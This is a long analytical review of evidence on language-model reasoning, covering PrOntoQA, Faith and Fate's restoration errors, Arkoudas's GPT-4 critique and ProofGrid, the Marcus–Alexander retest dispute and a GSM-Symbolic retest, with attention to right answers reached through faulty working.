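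The most permissive measure can be too lenient, because a proof passes if some path of valid steps leads to the conclusion, even if the model also wrote something false.

Saparov and He conclude that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability. This is reasonable for comparing models, or easy problems with hard ones, but it doesn't mean that a particular right answer has a valid proof. Suppose that a model guesses true or false at random whenever it fails to find a proof. Its label accuracy would then be p + (1 − p)/2, where p is its proof accuracy, and the two would be perfectly correlated. On the hardest problems with invented categories, InstructGPT's valid proof accuracy was 54.5%. If it guessed on the rest, it would get about 77% of the labels right, and 29% of those right answers would have no valid proof. Saparov and He compared overall rates and did not count right answers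 without valid proofs, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The agreement between labels and proofs also depends on the sentences about mips. In the version without them, a model could get nearly every label right whether or not its proofs were correct.

### Choosing among valid steps

InstructGPT seldom wrote an invalid step. In the longest problems about invented categories, about 93% of its steps were valid applications of the rule shown in the examples, and about 6% were invalid. Failed proofs most often first went wrong at a step that was valid but useless. For example, a proof that Max is loud might correctly go from "Max is a dorp" to "Max is a fendle", even though nothing in the problem connects fendles with being loud.

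In one published failure, the model had to decide whether Alex, a zumpus, was hot. It correctly derived that Alex was a dumpus, and applying one more rule would have shown that he was not hot. Instead it followed the rules that dumpuses are vumpuses and vumpuses are numpuses, where the chain ended. It then made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses, followed the categories until Alex was a zumpus again, concluded that he was feisty, and answered "True" when the right answer was "False". If the question had been whether Alex was *not* hot, the same faulty proof and answer would have counted as a success.

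The smaller models more often wrote an invalid step or skipped one. Larger models made those errors less often, and instead tended to choose steps that led in the wrong direction. InstructGPT sometimes returned to the right line of reasoning, but the longer it had been away from it, the less likely it was to return.

Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 of the hardest problems. Sampling 40 proofs for each problem and picking the one with the most support gave a valid proof accuracy of 56%. Showing the model examples in which the solver takes a wrong path and then backtracks gave 55%. Neither differs meaningfully from 54.5%. On some problems it got wrong, the model gave the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so drawing more samples could not be expected to help.

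When the categories were real and the statements true, the model did much better, and problems with five applications of a rule were no harder for it than problems with three. Saparov and He think the model used background knowledge to skip steps. Such a proof can be sound, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar categories.

These results give the brittleness critique mixed support. The model could apply a rule to creatures that do not exist, which is hard to explain as retrieval from its training text, but it did not search for a proof systematically.

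### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for where longer calculations go wrong. Early in 2023, GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Dziri and colleagues drew such calculations as graphs, with a point for each partial result and arrows leading to it from the numbers used to compute it. They could then compare every value a model wrote with the correct value.

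To work out 7 × 49 by the method taught in school, a student multiplies 7 by 9, writes down the last digit, carries the other, multiplies 7 by 4, adds the carry, and puts the sum in front of the digit already written. The table shows a correct calculation and two invented ones that both begin with the same mistake.

| Partial result | Correct | Mistake carried through | Mistake, then right answer |
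|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 56 | 56 |
| Digit to write down | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Digit to carry | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 × 4 plus the carry | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Final answer | 343 | 336 | 343 |

In the last column, joining 33 and 6 should give 336, but the answer is 343. Dziri and colleagues call this a restoration error, meaning that a value is correct even though the calculation written before it does not produce it. The triangle problem has the same form, since a model first calculated a side as 16 and later used the correct 13.

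Dziri and colleagues looked for restoration errors in GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt, and in GPT-3 after training on thousands of written-out calculations. The tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to make the largest possible total without choosing two that are next to each other. Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the list task, though the paper shows their frequency only in a chart. The researchers suspect memorisation is the cause. Luck and shortcuts are at least as plausible. In the list task, each number is either chosen or not, so a guess can easily be right, and a solver can reject a negative number without adding anything up.

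In multiplication, restoration errors made up almost none of the values the models wrote, but that share includes values from the many solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the right answers to multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, 82.3% had at least one error in the working, by far the highest false positive rate so far. Dziri and colleagues mention that this size was not in the training data, so the figure probably describes the specially trained GPT-3 working on problems larger than those it had practised.

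If Dziri and colleagues rounded the figure in the usual way, it is based on at least 62 right answers, so it doesn't come from just a handful of cases. But their program also counted a value as wrong if it did not appear in the standard method, so a calculation could be marked down for an unusual layout. Strict proof accuracy has the same problem. Dziri and colleagues do not separate these differences in layout from mistakes in calculation.

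Dziri and colleagues suggest that a model can get a product right when its working is wrong because its training text contained many multiplications with their answers and few with the steps. They also found that models got the first and last digits of a product right far more often than the whole answer, which suggests a shortcut. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in a similar way.

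GPT-3's failures at multiplication follow a pattern, which makes them better evidence for the brittleness critique than a list of odd mistakes. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on the written steps instead of just the answers did not fix the failures on larger problems. Its right answers on test problems also tended to involve partial calculations that had appeared more often in its training data.

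### Do errors have to add up?

Dziri and colleagues also argued that long calculations are hard for any model that writes one word after another. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability

(1 − ε)^n

A model that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. This is a serious problem for a model that never notices its mistakes.

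Their second result allows for recovery. If a model that has gone wrong returns to the right value with probability at most c at each step, its accuracy on very long calculations cannot be above

c / (c + ε)

With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, the ceiling is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε because a model is unlikely to hit the right value by accident after a mistake. But a model could also recover by checking its work, and if that raised c to 9%, the ceiling would be 90%. The mathematics therefore allows later models to succeed on long problems, but they need a way to catch their own errors. The examples of backing out of a wrong path did not give InstructGPT that ability in 2022.

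A model can recover from a mistake in two ways: it can find the mistake and redo the calculation, or it can write the right product after the wrong partial results. Scoring only final answers does not distinguish between them, although only the first produces sound working, at least from the correction onward.

No one appears to have repeated the count of faulty steps in right answers for later models, so there is no later figure to compare with the 82.3%.

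### GPT-4 and the 21 problems

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas, who had co-written a textbook on proof methods, tested GPT-4 on 21 problems, most of which he had made up himself, and questioned it about its answers. He thinks judging a system's reasoning requires reading its explanations, because reasoning means "*deriving* the right answer *for the right reasons*". By his account, GPT-4 solved none of the problems, and he concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

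When told that Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 AM and died at 11 PM, GPT-4 answered that it could not determine whether she was alive at noon. When asked to pick two numbers and multiply them, it wrote that 1405 × 1421 = 1,996,025, but the correct product is 1,996,505. The first four digits and the last one are right, which fits the shortcut that Dziri and colleagues describe.

Most of the 21 are plain wrong answers, so they say little about whether GPT-4's right answers were well supported. The best exception is a problem about a compiler, a program that translates arithmetic expressions into commands for a simple machine. The machine keeps a stack of numbers. The command "push 3" puts 3 on top, and "sub" takes the top two numbers and replaces them with the top one minus the one below it. To calculate 5 − 3, the compiler has to handle the second number first:

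- push 3, push 5, sub gives 5 − 3 = 2
- push 5, push 3, sub gives 3 − 5 = −2

Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to prove or disprove that the compiler always produces commands that give the right value. GPT-4 correctly answered that it does. It also chose a suitable kind of proof, which shows that the claim holds for single numbers and then that it holds for any expression if it holds for that expression's parts. But for addition, it put the commands for the two parts in the wrong order and treated "add" as if the machine could run it on an empty stack, where there is nothing to add. It then wrote that subtraction, multiplication and division worked in a similar way.

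The order of the numbers affects the result of subtraction but not addition, so the argument as written would apply equally well to a compiler that calculates 5 − 3 as −2. Arkoudas tested this by changing the compiler to handle the first number first, which makes the claim false. GPT-4 again declared the compiler correct and wrote a plausible proof. If only final answers were scored, GPT-4 would have passed the original question, and only the altered one would have revealed the flaw in its reasoning.

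A complete proof requires proving a more general claim, about a machine that may already have numbers on its stack, which Arkoudas called a tall order. He was more worried that GPT-4 did not notice its own errors. When he pointed them out, it apologised and made some of them again.

In another problem, five blocks stand in a stack. The second from the top is green and the fourth is not, and the question is whether a green block must sit directly on one that is not green. The answer is yes, because if the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, and if it isn't, the second sits on it. GPT-4 first said that the question could not be settled. After a correction, it gave the right answer and said that the conclusion was proved, but it had checked only two of the eight possible colourings and never gave the argument needed to cover them all.

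### How much the 21 problems prove

Arkoudas expected people to accuse him of picking out the failures. He replied that anything that has to be reliable is tested by looking for failures, and that a buyer who finds a flat tyre does not care that the other three are fine. This is a good reply if the claim is that engineers could use GPT-4's reasoning without checking it, because a few simple failures are enough to refute that claim.

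These mistakes are not enough to show that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable" of reasoning, as Arkoudas claims. He says that if a person made them and also gave many examples of flawless reasoning, he would suspect memorisation or cheating. But by that standard, it is hard to see what success could count against his claim. Saparov and He had already found that a weaker model mostly applied a rule correctly to invented creatures, where there was nothing to memorise. Their result and his are compatible if GPT-4 could take many single steps correctly but could not reliably combine them or detect when one was wrong.

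Language Log's *LLMs can't reason?* welcomed the paper in August 2023, and the post's author found it consistent with his own more limited experiments. One reader, Mehmet Oguz Derin, objected that the models could reason, but only to a limited depth, and pointed to research on giving them more room to reason. The reasoning models that appeared a year later write much longer chains of thought.

### Proofs that a program checks

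Arkoudas had judged only GPT-4 and expected language models to improve. He had also proposed that models write their reasoning in symbols so that a program could check it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, applied this idea in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks. They tested 24 models released from late 2024 onward.

In some tasks the model writes a proof. In others it checks one, or restores parts that the researchers have hidden or removed. The problems involve only logic and equations, and most use a proof language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The checking program ignores minor notation errors and reports the first real error. A proof that reaches the right conclusion therefore gets credit only if its reasoning holds.

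Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare one of the basic proof-writing tasks with MATH 500, a set of competition problems that researchers mark by final answers.

| Model | MATH 500, final answers | ProofGrid, basic proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The three models scored within four points of each other on final answers but as much as 59 points apart on proofs. The final-answer scores alone gave no reason to expect such a gap. The gap doesn't show that more than half of GPT-4.1's right answers on MATH 500 were false positives, because the problems are different and a model might reason soundly in English but struggle with an unfamiliar notation.

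The 94% result, from a 2025 model, is direct evidence of progress because each success is a proof that a program has checked.

Other tasks were much harder. On one that uses a more demanding form of logic, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although OpenAI had reported 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition marked by final answers. When the paper appeared, no model could solve ProofGrid's four challenge tasks, which cover writing proofs, checking them, and restoring hidden or missing parts. Models had the most trouble with tasks that required tracking many combinations at once or building a proof out of very small steps.

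The errors have also changed, and choosing a direction for the proof no longer seems to be the main weakness. In 2022, InstructGPT mostly went wrong by taking valid steps in the wrong direction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou find that the leading models often plan a proof well but make mistakes in carrying it out. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because a PrOntoQA proof needs only one rule, in plain English, while ProofGrid requires exact use of many rules.

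### Rejecting one's own inferences

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also asked models whether single inferences taken from the models' own proofs were valid. The models often rejected faulty inferences that they had used in a proof. For example, a model might argue in a long proof that p is true because q is true and p implies q, but correctly say no when asked separately whether p follows from those two statements.

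To measure this, they define an Epistemic Stability Index, which compares a model's judgments across related tasks, such as the inferences it makes in proofs and its verdicts on those inferences. They report that even the best models are highly unstable by this measure, including on tasks where the models score well.

In 2023 Arkoudas argued that GPT-4's errors showed it lacked basic concepts such as logical implication, and were not slips of the kind that careless or tired people make. That explanation fits poorly when a model can recognise the same error when shown it alone. The later models seem to have the concept but apply it unreliably, which is closer to a slip, though a far more frequent one than a trained logician would make. Such a model could check its finished proof one inference at a time, though how much this would help depends on how often it also rejects good steps.

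GPT-4 had shown the same instability earlier. It correctly stated that a complete graph with n points, in which every point is joined to every other, needs n colours if no two joined points can share a colour. But it also described a six-point graph as complete and coloured it with two colours.

The 2026 paper therefore substantially revises the 2023 verdict for newer models but leaves it in place for GPT-4. ProofGrid does not retest the 21 problems, so it can't show how many of them a newer model would solve. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed it so that models could not succeed by recalling facts or running a standard procedure, and they say it requires genuine logical reasoning. By that standard, a model that writes correct proofs for 94% of the problems in a task can reason, at least about problems of that kind. The 2023 complaint about inconsistency still holds, and so does the advice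 to have a program check any proof that matters.

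## GPT-3's commonsense mistakes and the first reply from newer models

The best-known public argument about what language models' mistakes mean began with everyday questions, such as whether a lawyer could go to court in a bathing suit. A person has to judge the answers to such questions, unlike the answers to multiplication problems, which a program can check. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published examples of GPT-3's mistakes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that newer models had stopped making most of them.

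Marcus began in January 2020 by testing GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. In one of his prompts, someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. GPT-2 gave the total as five. GPT-3 came out a few months later and was far more fluent, so he and Davis tested it too.

### The tests of August 2020

Marcus and Davis wrote about 80 prompts to test GPT-3's commonsense reasoning. OpenAI did not give them access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran the prompts for them, almost all at two settings. At one setting, GPT-3 always writes the most probable continuation, so the same prompt gives the same result every time. The other setting allows some randomness. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) includes all 157 runs.

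Most prompts were the start of a short story for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a defence lawyer finds on the morning of a trial that his suit trousers are stained, but he has a clean and stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court, and a bailiff shows him to the courtroom. In another, someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday, has not picked them up, and asks where they are. GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

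Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded from the tests reported in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 had "a poor grasp of reality" and that nobody could really trust what it wrote. They sorted its problems under six headings: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning; keeping track of objects and people; and remarks that do not follow from what came before.

They marked 71 of the runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it handled well. The failures therefore show that GPT-3 could go badly wrong on simple matters, but not how often it did.

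### Successes that a bad rule would explain

Some of the successes are more relevant to the question of right answers from wrong reasoning. In four prompts, a thirsty person absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of something into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell it because of a cold. With randomness turned off, GPT-3's continuations had the drinker end up in hospital when the addition was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and die when it was grape juice.

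Marcus and Davis marked the first three as successes and the fourth as a failure. But one bad rule, that the drinker comes to harm whatever is in the glass, would produce all four. Nothing in the three successes shows that GPT-3 could tell a poison from a fruit juice, and the fourth run suggests that it could not. (With randomness, the drinker sometimes came to no harm from the lubricant or the lotion either, so GPT-3 did not follow the rule consistently.)

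In another example, a prompt described a photograph of several artists, including Gustav Klimt and Andy Warhol, and gave the year Klimt died as 1918 and the year Warhol was born as 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was a fake. Marcus and Davis counted the answer as a success but warned against inferring that GPT-3 had compared the two dates, and they mentioned that someone had posted a faked photograph of this description on Facebook. They were just as cautious about arithmetic. GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two of six left and three joined, but when someone with 15 trophies sold five and added one, it answered 15 instead of 11.

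Of all the test results, these are the most like the false positives that markers counted in mathematics. GPT-3 wrote no chain of thought here, so there were no steps to mark. We can only compare the answers it gave to similar prompts and ask what method would produce them.

### Alexander's retest

Alexander (June 2022) described a cycle in *My Bet*. A company releases a model that does amazing things. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at something trivial and argues that the task needs real intelligence. A year or two later a bigger model of the same kind does the task, and the critic finds a slightly less trivial failure.

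Alexander then gave some of the old prompts to the newest version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four right. It now wrote that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. It still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate and suggested how the lawyer might explain himself. Alexander gave that answer half a point, for a total of 4.5 out of 6.

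Alexander blamed some of the remaining failures on the prompts. In one story, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub, goes home, and says, "My keys are now". GPT-3 put them in a purse, as a person continuing the story might. When Alexander instead asked where keys are if someone leaves them on a table in a bar and goes home, it answered that they were on the table. An earlier post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, reports the same effect with the original GPT-3, which handled Marcus's old GPT-2 questions well when the prompt presented them as questions to Stephen Hawking. An absurd continuation therefore does not prove that the model could not have answered the question, but a model whose answer depends so heavily on the framing is unreliable in just the way Marcus complained of.

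Alexander credited the improvement to size, but Marcus identified the newer version as InstructGPT, which had received extra training. Alexander's retest therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

### What a retest of failures leaves out

Suppose a model answers every question by tossing a coin and is right half the time. Take six questions it got wrong and ask them again. On average it will now get three right, although nothing about it has changed. The chance that it gets at least four right is

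(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 ≈ 34%

so a result like Alexander's would turn up in about one retest in three.

Retesting a newer model only on the questions an older one failed also hides any loss. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 80 questions correctly, and whether one gets a question right is unrelated to whether the other does. The newer model will correctly answer about 20 of the 40 questions the older one failed, which looks like a large improvement. It will also fail about 20 questions that the older one got right, but the retest doesn't include those.

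Davis made this objection within days. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) wrote that Alexander "could only detect improvement, not deterioration". They ran 80 of the original prompts on the newer version, including some that the older version had answered correctly.

| | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
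| GPT-3, 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Some answers got worse. The newer version gave the number of frogs on the log as five instead of seven. It dated the impossible photograph to 1928 or later, which accounts for Warhol's birth but not Klimt's death. In another story, Anna studies hard for a physics test and Lucy barely studies. The newer version gave Lucy the higher score, followed by the explanation that her study habits were more effective.

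The published runs also show that chance affected Alexander's results on his six prompts. He counted four as fixed, but the original GPT-3 had already answered two of those well at the other setting.

| Prompt | 2020, no randomness | 2020, some randomness | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | Failure | Failure | Right | Flawed |
| Table too wide for the doorway | Failure | Success | Right | Success |
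| Lawyer's bathing suit | Failure | Failure | Half right | Failure |
| Present for a boy who has a top | Failure | Failure | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | Failure | Not run | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Success | Failure | Right | Success |

In Davis and Marcus's 2022 test, the newer version got three of the six prompts right, the number expected from coin flips. The dry cleaner's prompt was the only one answered wrongly in every 2020 run and correctly in both 2022 tests. Davis and Marcus worded the prompt about the present slightly differently in 2022.

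Davis and Marcus's own comparison is also imprecise. With so few runs, the rise of five points has a margin of error of about 13 points each way, so it is consistent with anything from a decline of about 8 points to a gain of about 18. They marked strictly, failing a whole answer for one bad detail. In one answer, a diner without a spoon for his soup sensibly asks the waiter for one, but they failed it because it went on to suggest a fork if there were no spoons. The newer version often wrote longer answers, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. They found its mistakes subtler and its answers far less bizarre.

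The cranberry juice prompts show why the score can miss such a change. In the 2022 answers, the drinker tasted the bleach and spat it out, gagged on the lubricant, noticed no effect from the suntan lotion, and was told that the grape juice would probably be fine. Davis and Marcus counted two successes, one failure and one flawed answer, where the original had three successes and one failure. The newer version scored worse, but it no longer treated everything in the glass as poison, and it correctly presented the bleach as worse to drink than the grape juice.

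In *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a user reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly. With a 50% chance of getting each prompt right, a model would do this about once in 33,000 tries, so how the prompts were selected doesn't explain the perfect score. GPT-4 was better at these questions, unless it had already seen the answers.

### Published examples in the training data

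The other standard objection to retests is that once a critic publishes a failure, the prompt and the right answer may enter the next model's training data. The company may also write training examples to correct that failure. Marcus (2022), in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, raised this possibility and pointed out that outsiders cannot check because companies keep their training data secret.

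Others had already suspected that OpenAI was patching particular questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses a question about a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had once answered it with rambling inventions, but now replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. That uniformity is consistent with a deliberate fix, but Davis and Marcus found that the newer version's answers varied much less in general, even on a far-fetched prompt it still failed. The answer they got about the lawyer and the one Alexander got were almost identical for the first fifteen words. Uniform answers are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had patched a particular question.

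Marcus and Davis's rerun is better evidence, and it counts against a large leak of the questions into the training data at that time. They had put the whole set online in August 2020, often with a comment explaining the right answer. If the newer version had learned from that page, it should have scored far above 50%, and it should not have started getting the frog question wrong.

The case is less clear for GPT-4, because Alexander's post had also put several correct answers online by then. A commenter on the GPT-4 retest strongly suspected that OpenAI had included the questions in its training data. Another commenter reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Alexander had taken the same precaution in 2022, checking each prompt with a similar one of his own. Such checks would not detect training on many variants of a question, but a model that can answer any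 new variant after such training has learned to answer that kind of question.

### The example and the kind

Marcus did not dispute that the newer models got more of his examples right, but he argued that they still made the same six kinds of error on other examples. He thought they still had no "cognitive models of the world", only more text to match, so he and Davis could make them fail as easily as before. He offered to bet that, given access to GPT-4, they would find many failures within a day.

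He closed with a prompt that Davis had just tried. People had recently found that GPT-3 did better on some tests if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis wrote that Sally's cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added the phrase. GPT-3's answer was that someone must first bury the cow, which takes a few hours, and a new cow must then be born, which takes nine months, so the cow could be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

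This is one of the few cases in the exchange where the reasoning is written out. The two durations are about right, but combining them is a mistake because a new cow is not the same cow as Sally's. The answer was also wrong, so scoring only the final answer would have caught the mistake. But if Davis had asked whether the cow would be alive tomorrow, the same reasoning would have led to the correct answer, "no", and a marker who saw only that answer would have given it full credit.

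One answer does not show how GPT-3 usually handled the question. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) reports that some of its replies to the cow prompts were correct or acceptable, and says he somewhat cherry-picked the replies he published for failures.

### A five-year-old and the missing world model

Alexander (2022), in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined the bet on GPT-4 because he too expected Marcus to find failures. But he rejected the idea that odd mistakes show a model is missing a mental faculty. He asked a five-year-old girl Marcus's questions, and she scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He argued that a five-year-old reasons worse than an adult, but nobody thinks she lacks a part of the brain that adults have.

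The percentages match the 15 prompts of his first post. GPT-3's 4.5 out of 6 and the lower count of 5 out of 9 make 9.5 out of 15, or 63%, and the girl's 73% would be 11 out of 15. If that is where they come from, she was one and a half questions ahead, and each question was one that an earlier model had failed. The comparison is therefore little evidence of which of them reasoned better, but it is a counterexample to the claim that no one with a model of the world would make such mistakes.

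Making the same number of mistakes as the child cannot show that GPT-3 was on the same path, because two solvers may miss questions for unrelated reasons and reach their right answers by unrelated methods. Alexander was close to 50% confident that reasoning grows out of pattern matching as a brain or a network gets larger. He was more confident that the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were poor evidence that improvement would stop, since each model had improved on the one before.

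In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus (2022) answered that he had never claimed proof. He called the failures of such large and expensive systems "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should look at alternatives. This claim is weaker than the usual brittleness critique and much easier to defend.

### What would have counted against each side

Both men predicted that GPT-4 would have many failures, so finding them would not have counted against either man. Fixing one example also could not count against Marcus as long as he could find another failure of the same kind.

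Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. If so, it was also more likely to answer each kind of question correctly, which leaves only his claim that the models reach their right answers without understanding the world. A commenter on the GPT-4 retest suggested a fairer test, using a fixed set of questions from the kinds Marcus listed. If he was right, newer models should keep failing on them. Newly written questions, chosen by a rule agreed beforehand and also given to people, would have answered the objections about selection and leaks as well.

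Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films, explain the characters' motives and tell viewers when to laugh. Nobody can now run that test as he worded it, because the leading models are reasoning models and not just bigger versions of GPT-3.

A retest could more easily have contradicted Alexander's view. He had written that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two", so a lack of progress on one kind of question over several generations of models would have counted against him. GPT-4's answers to the published prompts supported his claim. But neither he nor Marcus and Davis examined how the models reached the answers they marked correct, apart from occasional comments such as the one about the photograph.

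### The forecasts in 2026

Alexander ended his second post with five forecasts. Three are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system that most people would agree matches human intelligence in all areas. Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules.

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus, 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agreed | Met in substance |
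| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague | Open |
| AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" too loose | Open |
| It will also need no shift to neurosymbolic systems | 66% | 20% | Open |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% | Open |

Marcus accepted the last two as bets. Alexander (2022) listed both men's probabilities together in *Open Thread 228* and ended the exchange there.

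The last forecast now depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. In May 2026, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander listed the landmark discoveries behind modern language models. The latest was chain of thought in 2024, two years after his forecast. If that was a new paradigm, the 40% forecast has probably failed already. He no longer relies on that forecast, and argues instead that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, that would not mean AGI is far off.

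The two clashed again in July 2025 over pictures. In 2022 Alexander had bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 an image model would manage at least three of five complicated scenes, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. A model needed only one correct picture in ten attempts to pass a scene. Like pass@k in mathematics, this rule makes it easier to pass by luck. A model that gets a scene right one time in ten would pass it 65% of the time. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports that GPT-4o got all five on the first try. Looking back, he agreed with the judges who had rejected earlier models, which he thought had got some scenes right "by coincidence".

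Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded that Alexander had won the bet but did not accept his conclusion. He repeated that published prompts can end up in the training data. He also reported that GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw a line of five figures that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. Such mistakes mostly involve parts and wholes, a problem he says he and Davis have discussed many times. Alexander (2025), in *Open Thread 390*, replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new, similarly difficult prompts, and that he had already admitted it failed on harder ones.

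Marcus also drew on psychology to argue that different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a single output rarely reveals the mechanism. He used this argument against Alexander's successes, but it applies equally to a single failure, such as the lawyer in the bathing suit.

He also predicted that at the end of 2027 it would still be easy to find failures of this kind that a teenager would notice. In February 2023, *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023* (Alexander, 2023) had given a 30% chance that in 2028 Marcus could still find at least three fairly normal situations in which the best language models make ridiculous errors. The models would have to make these errors more than half the time they were asked, so a single unlucky answer like the one about Sally's cow would not count.

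## Altered word problems and puzzles, 2024 to 2026

The retests of GPT-3 used so few hand-written prompts that one lucky answer could shift the result. From 2024 on, critics built larger tests. They took a kind of problem that models could apparently solve, changed something that should not matter to a sound reasoner, and counted how many answers were still right.

### What an altered problem can show

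Suppose a model solves word problems by using every number in the question. This often works because school problems seldom contain unneeded numbers. If the model is asked how many apricots are on 3 trees with 20 apricots each, it multiplies and answers 60. If we add that 4 of the apricots are unusually small, the right answer is still 60, but the model may subtract 4 and answer 56. According to the brittleness critique, the model didn't reach its first answer by reasoning either.

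How much a failure supports that conclusion depends on a ratio:

strength of the evidence = P(failure | shortcut) / P(failure | sound method)

If a model that uses a shortcut fails an altered problem 90% of the time and a sound reasoner fails it 2% of the time, failure is 45 times as likely for the model using the shortcut. But if the added words are so unclear that a sound reasoner fails 30% of the time, the ratio is only 3. The ratio also shrinks if the altered problem needs a much longer solution, the answer no longer fits in the model's output, or the scoring program misreads the answer.

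### GSM-Symbolic and the irrelevant clause

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned GSM8K word problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. The team reported that scores varied noticeably between versions and fell when the numbers changed. Adding a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer lowered scores by as much as 65%, the result that attracted the most attention. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The team took this as a sign of pattern matching, but GPT-4o kept about two thirds of its score, so whatever caused the drop did not affect all its answers.

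In 2026, other researchers reran the test on the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper appeared, and on two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had released the questions with changed names and numbers, but not the ones with irrelevant statements, so the researchers made their own. They took 1,000 questions, ten versions each of 100 problems, and used Claude Opus 4.6, prompted with three examples from Apple's paper, to add a statement to each that contained a number but should not change the answer. After they threw out the malformed results, 945 questions remained.

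On these 945 questions, the models' scores fell almost exactly as much as those of the models in Apple's paper. But many of the added statements were not clearly irrelevant. In one, officials reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the statements, and it classified only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. One of these mentioned a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors in a question about a smaller order. On the 117 questions, the models scored between 0 and 2 points lower with the added statement than without it, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

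GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the same model had dropped to 63.0% in Apple's test, so later training cannot explain why its drop disappeared. The retest would have been evidence of progress if only the newer models had passed. Because GPT-4o passed too, the retest mostly counts against the original test.

The researchers suggest that the models treated the added number as a hint, since people rarely mention a number for no reason. This is a fair defence when a statement could change the answer, but a weaker one in the apricot problem, because small apricots still count.

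### How far the retest clears the models

Apple's own questions were unavailable, so nobody outside Apple could check how many were ambiguous. The drops on the two sets were similar in size, which suggests but doesn't prove that the sets were alike.

The audit is also less reliable than it seems from the figure of 117. A second audit, by Claude Opus, accepted 36% of the statements, compared with 12% in the first. Agreement between the two was low (Cohen's kappa 0.32), about the same as among the people who marked GSM8K solutions in 2022. This disagreement matters less because the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either audit.

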